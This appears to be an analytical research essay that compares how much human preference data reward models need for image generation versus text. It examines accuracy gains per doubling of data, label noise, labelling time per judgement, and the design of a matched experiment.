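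Higher accuracy from joint training doesn't by itself show how many labels it saves. Adding written answers to a set of image pairs makes the dataset larger as well as more varied. To separate the two effects, one would have to add the same number of new image pairs instead and compare the gains. The gain from joint training could also be expressed as an equivalent amount of image data. If joint training raised accuracy on images by one point, and each doubling of the image data raised it by 0.7 points, joint training would help about as much as having 2.7 times the image data.

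The benefit may also be smaller for ordinary chatbots. Judging written answers about a picture is a lot like judging generated pictures, because both require recognising what the picture shows. Judging a chatbot's proof or cover letter doesn't require that skill.

### What each doubling of the data adds

Without a matched study, the best available comparison is between two separate data curves. Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.1 points of preference accuracy per doubling for summaries. Xu and colleagues gained 2.07 points over three doublings for images, or about 0.7 per doubling. It doesn't matter for this comparison that one team counted comparisons and the other prompts, because doubling the prompts also roughly doubles the comparisons. But much else differs:

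| | Summaries | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons | 1,000 to 8,000 prompts, or about 16,000 to 130,000 comparisons |
| Backbone | Language models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, already trained to write summaries | BLIP, with 70% of its transformer layers frozen |
| How people judged | One pair at a time | Ranking of 4 to 9 images |
| Agreement between raters | About 73% | About 65% |
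| Accuracy of an automatic measure without preference training | About 57% (word overlap with a human summary) | 57.8% (BLIP's similarity score) |
| Gain per doubling | About 1.1 points | About 0.7 points |

At these rates, one more point of accuracy takes about 1.9 times as much data for summaries and 2.7 times as much for images. Images may need more data, or the image model may have already learned most of what it could from this kind of data, in which case images need less. The gain per doubling is consistent with both explanations.

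Part of the difference comes from noise in the test labels. Suppose a reward model picks the majority's candidate with probability p, and a test label departs from the majority with probability q. The model matches the label if both follow the majority or both depart from it, so the measured accuracy is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q + (1 − 2q)p

Each point of real improvement therefore shows up as only 1 − 2q points. This factor is about 0.68 for summaries, where agreement is 73%, and 0.55 for images, where agreement is 65.3%. The real gains per doubling would then be about 1.6 points for summaries and 1.2 for images, which raises the image gain from 63% to 77% of the summary gain. This correction is rough because both teams tried to make their test labels cleaner than average. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, chose between reward models using only validation labels that they expected to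 match their own judgement about 80% of the time.

Chance could explain the rest. If the image models trained on 1,000 and 8,000 prompts disagree on a fifth of the test pairs, the standard error of the 2.07-point gain is between 0.6 and 2.1 points. The lower figure assumes that all 6,399 test comparisons are independent, and the higher one treats each of the 466 prompts as a single observation. With test labels as noisy as those for images, the summary curve would have gained about 0.9 points per doubling, or 2.7 over three doublings, which is about one standard error above 2.07 even with the lower figure. The summary figure is also uncertain. The order of the data and the starting weights affected the results, so Stiennon and colleagues trained each model with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the best.

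The backbone also affects how much accuracy improves with more data. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of prompts from 4,000 to 8,000, accuracy rose by 0.4 points with BLIP and by 1.1 points with CLIP. The gain with CLIP is the same as the average gain for summaries.

PAL provides one more estimate for images. On test pairs that don't overlap with the first version of Pick-a-Pic, accuracy was 70.0% after training on that version and 70.5% after training on the second, which is about 1.5 times as large. That is a gain of 0.9 points per doubling of the data, but given the reported uncertainties, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to more than two. Together, the curves give no good reason to think that accuracy grows at different rates for images and language.

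### The case that images need fewer labels

Yoon and colleagues removed single defects from generated images with a hundred to several hundred labels. In 2023 they wrote that they knew of no analogous results for language models or for GANs, an older type of image generator. They were contrasting diffusion models with other generators rather than images with language, and they attributed their success to the way a reward model can guide a diffusion model while it is producing an image.

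In the tench experiment, guidance by the first reward model cut the share of images with human faces from 68.6% to 17.8%. When the researchers used the same reward model only to filter out low-scoring images, the share fell to about 30%, and they had to discard nearly three-quarters of the images.

Discarding bad outputs works for any generator, including a language model, so it allows a fairer comparison between the domains. It worked better for the broken bedrooms, where the researchers had about 900 labels. The share of bad images fell from 12.6% to 4.2% or 2.3%, depending on how strictly they filtered. A few hundred labels might well be enough for an equally narrow text task, such as stopping a chatbot from ending every answer with a question. The evidence is therefore stronger that narrow tasks need few labels than that image tasks do.

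How easily people can see a fault is a poor guide to how many comparisons a reward model needs to learn it. People can see the faults in an image at a glance, which makes labelling faster, but a reward model doesn't necessarily learn those faults from general preferences. HPS v2 was trained on roughly 798,000 choices, yet it barely beat chance on structural faults in a test by Hong and colleagues. Reward models for summaries did well on an error that is easier to miss. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did or said something. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on fewer than 65,000 comparisons, scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. The two tests aren't equally difficult, and the language model had probably learned to track who did what before it was trained on any preferences.

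Strong pretrained features are another argument for smaller image datasets. PAL matched or beat PickScore on Pick-a-Pic by training only about 6 million parameters on top of frozen CLIP. It did no better with features from PickScore, which had already been tuned on hundreds of thousands of comparisons (70.2%, compared with 70.5% for ordinary CLIP features). CLIP had evidently learned most of the relevant features from captions.

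But the small network still learned from hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and Chen and colleagues did not report how well it would do with, say, 10,000. Frozen language models also provide useful features. The automatic measures in the table above, which use no preference data, start at about 57% in both domains, so they give no sign of an initial advantage for images.

### The case that images need as many or more

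One argument for larger image datasets is that taste in pictures varies more than judgements of text. The lower agreement rate for images seems to support this, though much of the gap could come from how similar the candidates were. If lasting differences of taste mattered in these datasets, a model that represents several tastes should clearly beat one that represents only one. Chen and colleagues found little sign of this on real labels in either domain. Giving their model, PAL, extra prototypes to represent more tastes hardly helped with summaries, and on Pick-a-Pic PAL already beat the best earlier model with a single prototype.

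Existing datasets don't show that reward models need more preference data for images than for text. One proposed explanation is that strict guidelines and a few very active users can hide differences in taste in these datasets. Data collected from a wider range of people might show that images do need more.

The growth of preference datasets is also used as an argument, but it mainly shows how much data developers could get cheaply. General-purpose image datasets grew from about 130,000 comparisons in 2023 to 1.5 million and then 5 million. Language datasets have grown even more, to 15 million forum votes and 26 million mostly machine-labelled pairs. A large dataset doesn't show that a smaller one would have failed, especially as each doubling still helps a little.

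UnifiedReward is a partial counterexample. One of its sources was a collection with 700,000 human votes on images, but Wang, Zang and colleagues used only 25,600 pairs from it. They used the reward model to select training data for image generators. The model compared a generator's outputs in pairs, then scored each output individually. The highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser became a new training pair. The researchers report consistent improvements from this method, so fewer than 70,000 image samples, together with data from other tasks, were enough for a useful reward model, though more might have produced a better one.

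The strongest argument for continuing to collect preference data is that new generators make old labels less useful. HPSv3's newer data brought a large gain on recent images, which is consistent with this, although the dataset was also bigger. The gain was much smaller for Pick-a-Pic, where training on the second version instead of the first added only half a point. But the second version extends the first, so the generators may not have changed much.

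Text outputs also became harder to judge as generators improved. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human summary, agreed with raters about 57% of the time on outputs from their starting generator, but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on outputs from the generator they had trained with human feedback. Their reward models still reached 62% on such outputs. Labels about taste in images probably go out of date faster than labels about whether an answer is correct, but text preferences also include tone and style, which can change just as quickly.

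### Time per judgement

Comparing images is clearly faster than comparing texts, at least when each person makes a single quick choice. The table lists the reported times and an estimate for longer texts that assumes a reading speed of 250 words per minute.

| Judgement | Time |
|---|---|
| Marking one image for an obvious defect (Yoon and colleagues) | 0.5 to 1.2 seconds |
| Choosing between two images (Ma and colleagues) | 6 to 10 seconds |
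| Comparing two short summaries of a Reddit post (Stiennon and colleagues) | About 2 minutes or more |
| Comparing two 500-word answers | At least 4 minutes, for reading alone |

The first row is the total labelling time divided by the number of labels. Yoon and colleagues took less than two minutes to label 100 images of handwritten sevens, at most five for 600 images that might contain stray text, and about 15 for 900 images of bedrooms. These labels are binary, so they show less about fine differences than comparisons would. The time for summaries includes the time raters spent writing notes before they read the post.

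At two minutes per summary pair and eight seconds per image pair, 1,000 hours of work yields 30,000 summary comparisons or 450,000 image comparisons. The image dataset is 15 times as large, a difference of nearly four doublings. At 0.7 points of accuracy per doubling, the extra data would add about 2.7 points. An image project can therefore gain less accuracy from each doubling and still need less labeling time than a text project.

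Images are usually faster to compare than text, but quality control can cancel out the time saved. Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each new image pair. At six to ten seconds per judgment, each pair would take about one to three minutes of rater time, similar to a single comparison of summaries. The time per judgment also depends on what the rater has to read or verify. A rater can tell which of two one-line replies is more polite in a few seconds, while an expert might need several minutes to check whether a picture of a historical battle shows the right uniforms.

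### What a matched experiment would need

Vision–language models make a fair test possible because the same backbone can process both text and images. The same raters could judge both, and researchers could choose candidates so that raters agreed on, for example, 75% of pairs in each domain. They could match task breadth by pairing a narrow image task with a narrow text task, such as spotting watermarks in images and unwanted advertising in answers, and then repeat the test with general requests in both domains. They would train the reward models on 1,000 to 64,000 comparisons from each domain, with one comparison per prompt.

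The comparison would still not be perfectly equal, since the backbone may have learned more about language than about images before the experiment. Repeating the test with several backbones would show how much this matters.

The test sets would have to be larger than usual. The difference between 0.7 and 1.1 points per doubling adds up to 1.2 points over three doublings. If the smallest and largest models disagree on a fifth of the pairs, detecting that difference at two standard errors would require about 11,000 independent test comparisons in each domain. Over the six doublings from 1,000 to 64,000, the difference would be twice as large, so about 2,800 would be enough. At the times given above, 2,800 comparisons would take about six hours for images and more than 90 for summaries.
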